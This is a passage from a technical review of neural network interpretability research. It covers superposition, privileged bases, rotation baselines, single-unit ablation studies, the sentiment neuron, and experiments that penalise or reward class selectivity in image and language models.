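where Wᵢ is feature i's direction and Iᵢ its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features well. The right-hand sum is the interference, where feature i shows up in the readout for feature j. With zero bias it costs nothing when Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, because the ReLU removes it. This is why three directions at 120 degrees, with overlaps of −0.5, work so well. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels that, but it also lowers the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. Without a ReLU, negative overlaps cost as much as positive ones, and the extra features aren't worth having.

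The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of units, so a layer of several thousand units could in principle hold far more features than it has units. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Some of the better evidence from a real language model comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who studied the Pythia family of models. As Shi and colleagues describe it, single neurons in the early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other token combinations in the test. Superposition predicts that neurons which are ambiguous individually can identify a feature together. But the features weren't counted in the experiment, so it doesn't show that there were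 more features than neurons.

### Why any unit should have a clean meaning

If features can point in any direction, we need to explain why some units have clear meanings. In the example with fur, wheels and lettering, nothing ties the three directions to the units. The readouts depend only on the angles between features, so turning all three directions by 60 degrees would leave every readout unchanged. But unit A would then respond positively to wheels alone, because its meaning depends on the triangle's arbitrary orientation.

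Some layers have no privileged basis, in the terminology of Elhage and colleagues. A researcher could rotate the activations, apply the reverse rotation to the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically but has different units. Their examples include word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. So it makes little sense to ask what one number in such a list means.

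An elementwise nonlinearity, which is a function applied to each unit separately, changes this. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −4. A ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the network instead rotated the totals by 45 degrees, applied the ReLU and rotated them back, it would get 3.5 and −3.5. The rotation no longer cancels out, so the units' own axes are special and form a privileged basis. This happens in convolutional layers and in the transformer layers where researchers usually study neurons. A privileged basis favours features that line up with units but doesn't guarantee them, and superposition works against this alignment.

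Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity causes the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Instead of applying the nonlinearity to each unit, Bird applied it along other chosen directions, such as 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. Before training, the activations did not cluster around these directions. After training they did, and they showed no alignment with the units. This is good causal evidence, but the networks were very small, and activations can cluster around an axis that doesn't stand for one recognisable thing.

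*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that supports the same conclusion. Suppose two networks are trained on the same task and, at each of two adjacent layers, weighted sums of one network's activations (plus constants) reproduce the other's. The paper proves that every unit the task uses in the earlier layer of one network must then match a single unit in the other, apart from scaling. A ReLU unit has a kink where its total input crosses zero, and a weighted sum can't smooth that kink away, so the kinks in the two networks must line up, and therefore the units must match. A harder task forces a layer to use more units, so more of them must match.

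The theorem applies most fully to networks that have no more units than they need, but developers usually build networks with more. It also concerns whether two networks have the same units, not whether people can label those units. For example, both networks could have the same unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars.

### Are units more meaningful than random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. For both, they collected the images that produced the strongest responses, using images that the network had not trained on. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one random direction selected 2s with a loop at the lower left, and another selected digits with a round stroke at the top. These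 sets looked as coherent as the ones for single units, and the same was true in AlexNet. If that is right, people who label units are interpreting an arbitrary set of directions and would find as much meaning in a random set.

Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, but Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison using the overlap scores of Network Dissection. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The number should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction.

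The rotation destroyed no information. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the layers above a rotated layer. The network started at 50.3% accuracy and reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a different set of scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matching concepts dropped in both. So a layer can be just as useful to the network while its units are much harder to label.

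The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues show the top images for a direction in the rotated layer that matched heads, and these images look highly consistent. Over the whole dataset, though, that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the top images, so they could not have seen this difference. Shi and colleagues report a similar result in BERT, where the top sentences for random directions form coherent patterns about as often as those for neurons.

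The rotation test is therefore the better evidence, and it shows that the units of these networks are special, though it is less clear how special. A match is all or nothing, so a modest fall in overlap could push many concepts below the cut-off, and 80% fewer matches need not mean that the directions are 80% less meaningful. A random rotation is also a weak baseline, and doing better than it doesn't show that the units are the best available set of directions.

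The alignment between concepts and single units can also vary with how an image network is trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, accuracy barely changed but far fewer concepts matched a unit. They suspected that the rescaling lets training rotate a layer's axes more easily.

### Other ways to get a mixed unit

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer of two units, A and B, stores only fur and wheels, in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Fur adds 0.71 to both units, while wheels add 0.71 to A and subtract 0.71 from B. Unit A responds equally to both features, as before, but the layer has a dimension for each feature, so they don't interfere. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this case from superposition. *Encoding and Propagation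 of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity in general as a by-product of the choice of coordinates, though it grants that nonlinear functions "somewhat encourage" features to line up with units. That underrates the nonlinearity, given how much interpretability Bau and colleagues lost by rotating a layer's axes.

Chance may also play a part. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many units as features, so each feature could have had its own unit. Training starts from random weights, and one unit may happen to begin as the closest match for two features. Training then strengthens both connections, and noise or a penalty on having many active units can keep both features on that unit. They demonstrated this mainly in simplified models but also saw it in trained ones. Such a unit would be mixed only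 by chance, and another training run might separate the two features.

Single neurons may well be polysemantic even before training, when a network's weights are random, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They suggest that the input data may already be in superposition, and that an untrained network largely preserves that superposition. They illustrate this with another case of three features squeezed into two numbers, which they pass through a small random network. They leave open whether this happens in language models.

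One way to tell these explanations apart is to give a network more units. If units respond to unrelated things because there are too few of them, adding more should reduce the mixing. In toy models, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that larger layers did have more units devoted to one feature. But many units were already devoted to one feature while features still outnumbered units, and the share of such units peaked at one unit per feature. Zhou and colleagues expanded the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a real image network, from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point, and many more concepts matched a unit. Increasing the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. This is only weak evidence that the original layer had too few units, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept even if its units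 are just as mixed.

Shi and colleagues report a more recent experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several smaller ones and divided its connections among them, keeping the total number of connections fixed. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all in networks that had the most features per neuron. Mixed units therefore seem to reduce a network's performance, as the theory of interference predicts. Random splits did almost as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on knowing which features to separate.

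According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network, and researchers sometimes infer a cause without this measurement. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that units in a late stage of an image network were significantly more polysemantic than those in the previous stage. The paper interprets this as a sign that deeper layers pack in concepts using techniques like superposition. But a rotation or an unlucky initialisation could produce the same score, because the index measures how units respond, not how many features the layer holds.

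Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the features are merely rotated, a better set of directions exists, and it is no larger than the set of units. If they are in superposition, any complete list of features must be longer than the list of units, which is why sparse autoencoders use large dictionaries. Even a correct list would not give perfectly clean detectors. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that some directions in superposition must themselves be polysemantic. For example, in the three-feature layer, the direction for fur still reads −0.5 when the image contains only wheels, and the ReLU is needed to remove this error.

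## Do selective units matter more to a network than other units?

Ablating a unit can test whether a network depends on it, which a clear label does not show. If selective units matter more than other units, ablating them should do more damage.

### The experiments of 2018

Morcos and colleagues made this comparison in three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and was trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the third was a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero, recorded how much the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose on test images, and compared the rise with the unit's class selectivity index.

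In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. A value of 1 would mean that the more selective of any two units always did more damage, and 0 would mean no such tendency. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

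They also compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training data. To force a network to memorise, they shuffled the labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck" and no general rule could help. When they zeroed larger and larger random sets of units, the memorising networks lost accuracy on the training images sooner. The same happened when they added random noise to all the units, which disturbs every direction, not only the units' own axes.

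Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, the five most accurate on new images also withstood ablation better than the five least accurate. In another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule does, so a randomly chosen direction in a network that memorises is more likely to hold something the network needs.

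Batch normalisation made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggested that highly selective units may harm a network. This suggestion has weaker support than their other claims, because batch normalisation changes many things about training, and lower selectivity could accompany better performance without causing it. A proper test requires training networks directly for or against selectivity, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later did in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*.

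Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results may not extend to units selective for a feature, such as stripes, rather than a class. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita of units that respond to edges at a particular angle. In that study, ablating the units with the strongest preference for one angle reduced accuracy more than ablating those with the weakest.

### A small average can hide a large loss

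Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They ablated units in AlexNet and ResNet18 image networks and measured the loss of accuracy overall and for each class. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet and others on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

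Both results are possible because the overall figure is an average over 365 classes. The test set had 200 photographs of each class, or 73,000 in total, so a fall of 0.2 points means about 146 fewer photographs classified correctly. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, which together make up about half of the net loss. Even if removing a unit cut accuracy on one class from 100% to zero and left the other classes unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.27 points.

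Other units behaved like the bed unit. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But in the last of those layers, more than half the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few unrelated classes.

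With 365 classes, the worst-hit class would show some loss even if removing a unit caused mistakes at random. So the result needs a baseline, and Zhou and colleagues used random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, this leaves

h′ = h − (h·v)v

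When v points along one unit's axis, the formula sets that unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which is ordinary ablation. Removing a random direction erases as much activity, on average, as removing a unit, because the squared coordinates of h have the same sum in any rotated basis. The comparison between the two is therefore reasonably fair.

Zhou and colleagues found that, in both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that they had to magnify the graph's scale a thousandfold to show it.

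Selectivity did predict this kind of damage, in that removing a unit with higher class selectivity tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues could also partly predict which class that would be, by training a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets, using either the units' selectivity for each class or their overlap with human-labelled concepts. For units in two other AlexNets, its predictions were correct 38% to 39% of the time, out of 365 possible classes. This is useful evidence for unit labels because it connects what a unit responds to with what the network loses when that unit is removed.

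Another experiment picked a class and repeatedly removed the unit in the last convolutional layer whose removal most hurt performance on that class. Removing five units lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. So a class depends on a small group of units. But the experiment chose units by how much their removal hurt performance, not by their selectivity, so it doesn't show that the important units are the selective ones.

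The two papers agree on most of the facts. In both, removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, and the units whose removal reduces it most are not the selective ones. Both also find that batch normalisation reduces the information individual units carry about particular classes. They disagree about which measure of importance to use. The bed unit helps explain why a network classified a particular photograph as a bedroom, but it explains very little about why the network is accurate in general.

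The averaging argument doesn't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, however. It works well for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten each, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Something else must explain the weak correlation in one of those networks and the negative correlation in the other.

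### Comparing units from different layers

The mixing of layers is a likely candidate. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each network. They recorded only whether each unit was on or off for each image, and calculated how much this revealed about the image's class. They also calculated an information-based version of class selectivity. They then ranked the units by each measure and removed them in order, starting from the top or the bottom.

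When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a digit network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing units at random, which agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. But most of the low-ranking units were in the first layer, where units detect general patterns that every later layer depends on. Units in the second layer carried more information about the class, but many of them duplicated one another. When the researchers ranked the units within each layer separately, the result reversed in networks with ReLU units, and removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most damage.

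This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | early | 0.3 | 6 |
| C | late | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | late | 0.8 | 2 |

In each layer, the more selective unit does more damage. Across all four units, though, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6.

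The paradox can't be the whole explanation either, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive relationship even when they checked the layers of their convolutional networks separately. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Both networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found that the relationship was weak in networks trained that way. Amjad and colleagues also removed many units together, while Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity by removing one at a time. Differences between layers could also produce part of the correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between selectivity and damage to one class, because it covers all the units of AlexNet together.

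### Backup copies

Removing one unit at a time can underestimate how much units matter when they duplicate each other. Suppose two units each have an activation of 3 on buses and 0 on everything else, and the network answers "bus" whenever their sum is above 2. Removing only one of them leaves the sum on a bus at 3, so the network still recognises every bus and neither unit seems to matter. Removing both reduces the sum to 0, and the network no longer recognises any buses.

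Amjad and colleagues found extensive redundancy in one 500-unit layer of their CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect in a digit network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. They found pairs of units that did more damage when removed together than the sum of the damage from removing each separately. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. The most important unit in this network was not the one with the clearest role. Removing it alone still lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and affected four different digits most. Another unit, which served almost only the digit 1, was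 much easier to interpret, and removing it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a far more extreme case in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, a study of 21 language models. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until the model collapsed, which often took fewer than ten neurons. They tried every combination of the critical neurons in two models, each of which had four. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

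| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 17.9 |
| any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| all four | about 1.6 million |

Ablating neurons one at a time would have given no indication that these four mattered so much. Qin and colleagues did not choose them for their selectivity, and there is no sign that they represent any particular concept. In three models with at least 70 billion parameters, removing the critical neurons reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, including those for mathematics, coding and factual questions.

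Selectivity can also miss units that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two units that are each on half the time. Suppose an image shows a dog whenever exactly one of them is on, and a cat otherwise. Each unit is then on for half of the dogs and half of the cats, so its selectivity is zero. Together they determine the class of every image, but removing either one would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

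### What a damaged network can recover

Networks can also recover from damage with more training. In separate experiments, Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. After one more pass through the training data, the network was within a percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and the network still came within four points of its original score.

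So a trained network may depend on a unit that the task doesn't require. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation, in general, measures the effect of removing a unit from a network that learned to work with it, and cannot show whether a network needed to learn such a unit.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, makes a network spread information across more of its units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off half of that layer's units at each step. Its overall accuracy was 2% lower than the ordinary network's. Removing any one unit from that layer reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than in the ordinary network, and fewer of the layer's units matched a human concept. Removing units from the layer below did more damage than before, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as compensation.

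### Zero or the average

Whether it does less harm to fix a unit's activation at zero or at its average depends on the unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes nothing for 95% of images, whereas setting it to 0.5 changes its activation on those images too. This may be why the average did more damage than zero in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. If a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, setting it to the average does less harm, because zero is outside the range that the later layers normally receive from it.

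Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few cases they found their networks slightly more robust with the average. Neither constant is right for all units, so a result is more convincing if it holds with both.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model shows that how important a unit appears depends on what researchers remove and what they measure. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on those units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them was highly predictive by itself.

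Radford and colleagues found that a threshold on a single unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

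In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of reviews.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron alone | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
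| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

The classifier did almost as well without the neuron as with it, and on the first set it did slightly better without it. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units. On the first set, most of these groups did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

Radford and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't follow from their numbers. Adding the other 4,095 units raised accuracy by only 0.58 points over the neuron alone, but that would also happen if those units repeated the neuron's information, and Donnelly and Roegiest's results suggest that they mostly did.

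The neuron may still be important to the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the input to a classifier, which they then retrained, and left the language model intact. Their experiment shows that the information is available elsewhere, but not which copy the model uses to generate text. The only direct evidence on that question is the steering experiment, in which changing this one unit changed the text. A unit can strongly influence the output even if the network could work without it.

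### Groups of neurons in language models

Later researchers have mostly removed neurons in groups, which reduces the problem of backup copies. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained several translation networks on different data. They ranked each neuron by how closely its activations matched those of some neuron in another network, reasoning that networks would independently learn the same neurons only if those neurons were important. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points.

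That ranking doesn't measure selectivity. Dalvi and colleagues made a second ranking by training a classifier to identify properties such as parts of speech from the neurons' activations, and ordering the neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. Removing the top neurons in the second ranking hurt translation less than removing the top neurons in the first, but more than removing the bottom neurons in the first. So neurons that track grammar matter to translation, but other neurons matter more.

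Studies of newer models report larger differences between the effects of disabling selective and random neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons as tied to grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. Differences between layers therefore can't explain the result.

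*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) covers seven language models. For each of several grammatical rules, the researchers found the 1% of units that responded most selectively. Removing these units by setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on that rule by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Replacing the outputs with their average also did more damage to the selective units' rule than doing the same to random units. But selectivity again did not fully predict how much units mattered. Some rules engaged much the same units across different sets of sentences, yet removing those units did no more damage than removing less consistent ones.

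Comparing selected neurons with random ones is a weaker test than it seems, because a model can contain a handful of neurons whose removal ruins its performance, as Qin and colleagues' results show. Removing a selected group that happens to include them will do enormous damage, and a random group will almost never include them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to earlier claims that language models contain a "language network" like the one in the brain. Researchers had supported those claims by zeroing the supposed language neurons, and the paper argues that they may only have removed outliers.

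Disturbing random groups of units doesn't always do less damage than disturbing selective ones. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes attempts to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, by disturbing units in models that process both pictures and text. Disturbing units that a standard test had linked to language produced naming errors like those of real patients. Disturbing random groups of the same size matched the patients' errors equally well, at least when the researchers pooled the results over all patients.

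A better test is whether removing a group of neurons harms the ability it supposedly serves more than it harms another ability. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applies this test to Chinese and English in 17 models. Removing the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model. Removing the neurons selected for English did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese in 12 of the 17, although the test used only 44 sentences per language and may have missed small effects. Taking both languages together, removal hurt the targeted language more than the other in all 17 models.

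The researchers had selected the neurons by multiplying each one's activation by its gradient, which quickly estimates the effect of setting it to zero. When they estimated importance another way, the difference between Chinese and English reversed. The only conclusion that held under both methods was that most of the models have some neurons specific to a language. Which language stands out, and how clearly, depends on the measure of importance.

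## Can a network work without selective units?

Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks from the start to have either more selective or less selective units, then compared their accuracy.

### Putting selectivity into the loss

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss of an image classifier:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

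The sum is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For each class c, ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to the class, and y_c is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Only the correct class contributes, so the sum equals minus the logarithm of that class's probability. The loss is 0.69 when this probability is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1.

The term μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index for every channel, averaged it within each layer, and then averaged the layer means. Averaging all the channels at once would have given too much weight to the deeper layers, which have more channels. They left out the output layer because its units have to be class selective for the network to classify anything.

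The coefficient α sets how strongly training penalises selectivity, if α is negative, or rewards it, if α is positive. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the mean to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, about as much as raising the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.57. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starts for each value of α.

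### Less selectivity costs little, and more is harmful

They trained one residual network, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They trained another, ResNet20, and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results as the penalty grew.

| Network | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.57% |
| ResNet18 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
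| ResNet18 | 0.12 | about the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 (no penalty) | baseline |
| ResNet20 | about 0.09 | no loss |
| ResNet20 | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 (no penalty) | baseline |
| VGG16 | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

ResNet18's accuracy rose by two points when its units were made less selective, and it fell below the starting level only when mean selectivity dropped under about 0.10. The gain doesn't prove that selectivity had been lowering accuracy, since many kinds of penalty improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest reward tested, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

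Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simpler explanations for this collapse. The first was that rewarding selectivity left many units in ResNet20 permanently at zero, which would effectively shrink the network. Accuracy still collapsed when they used a version of ReLU that prevents this. The second was that units can get a high selectivity index by being inactive on nearly all images, as in the extreme cases that Gale and colleagues constructed. But when ResNet20's accuracy had already dropped five points, most of its units were still active on more than 80% of images.

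The penalty also lowered the units' precision, so the result doesn't depend on the index alone. The penalty's effect varied with depth. Penalising only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and barely affected ResNet20. Penalising only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse.

### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up any selectivity. Suppose one unit activates at 1 on cats and 0 on dogs, and another does the reverse, so both have an index of 1. Training could replace them with a unit that activates at 6 on cats and 5 on dogs, and another that activates at 5 on cats and 6 on dogs. Each new unit has an index of 1/11, or about 0.09. But subtracting the second from the first still gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so later layers can distinguish the animals as easily as before. This could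 realistically happen, because Zhou and colleagues had shown that a network works just as well when a rotation spreads a layer's concepts across its units.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in ResNet18 and ResNet20 whether the penalty had only moved selectivity to other directions. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding weighted sums of one layer's activations that correlate as closely as possible with weighted sums of the other's. Rotating a layer doesn't change the result, so if selectivity had only moved, a penalised network should resemble an unpenalised one about as closely as two penalised networks resemble each other. The resemblance between penalised and unpenalised networks was significantly weaker than that at every penalty strength except the mildest in ResNet18, and it weakened further as the penalty grew.

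This shows that the penalty changed the layers in a way that no rotation could undo, but the change might have had little to do with selectivity. Their other check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, they searched for the rotation with the highest mean selectivity, then calculated the index along the new axes on fresh images. They first shifted the values on each axis so that the lowest was zero, which also removed any constant that a unit had added to its activations to lower its index. The selectivity they recovered was always higher than that of the units, as expected from a search for the maximum, but it fell as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in general, at least on average, though a few highly selective directions could survive in a layer without raising its average much.

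In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered about the same selectivity whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output protects these layers. This is plausible because the output layer separates the classes using weighted sums of the activations it receives, so the layers just before it must contain directions that distinguish the classes, even if no single unit does. In these layers, the penalty may have done little more than move selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

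### Does this make selective units uninformative?

In a summary of the work for a general audience, Meta AI (2020) compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car. It argued that if networks can recognise cats perfectly well without "cat neurons", researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on them.

The experiments show that a network trained under a penalty can find a solution without selective units. An ordinary network has found a different solution, and its selective units may still be essential to it. AlexNet's bed unit, for example, would matter just as much for recognising youth hostels even if another network could recognise them some other way. To explain a particular network, researchers have to study the solution it learned.

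The experiments do refute the argument that selective units must be important because networks keep learning them. They also undermine the idea that selectivity is a sign of a good network.

It is harder to judge how much these results reveal about units that detect parts or textures, because the index measures selectivity for whole classes. A unit that responds only to vertical edges scores close to zero if every class contains such edges, so the penalty does little to suppress it. A fur detector would score higher, because only four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals (cats, deer, dogs and horses). A perfect one, with an activation of 10 on those four classes and 0 on the rest, has an index of (10 − 3.33)/(10 + 3.33) = 0.5. In a network with a mean selectivity of 0.01, no more than about one unit in 50 could score that high. So ResNet20 apparently managed with almost no clean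 fur detectors, though it lost two points of accuracy. The gain in ResNet18 is much weaker evidence, because a network with a mean selectivity of 0.22 could still contain many such detectors.

### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the first stages of training to find out why networks learn class-selective units if they don't need them. They tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the first three of the network's four groups of layers. It stayed high in the last group.

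Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the three earlier groups, using α = −20. When the penalty began at the start of training, the network was significantly less accurate for as long as the penalty remained. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, accuracy was nearly the same as without it. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy.

They conclude that selective units in the earlier layers are left over from a brief period early in training when the network depends on them. They tentatively suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so its early and late layers compute similar things, and the late layers can use class information from the early ones as a crude shortcut. In support, they found that activity in early and late layers was much more alike in the first few epochs than afterwards.

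The evidence that the network *needs* selectivity at this stage is weaker. A network penalised for selectivity only in the first four epochs had recovered by epoch 20, so any damage was temporary. The penalty was also very large. A mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. A penalty that large could disrupt an untrained network regardless of what selectivity does. With a weaker penalty (α = −1), applying it from the start of training made little difference.

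Their ablations of the fully trained network match the pattern across layers that Leavitt and Morcos found. Removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random channels in the three earlier groups of layers, but more damage in the last group. Selective units near the output are therefore part of how this network classifies images, even if some other network could work without them.

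### Robustness

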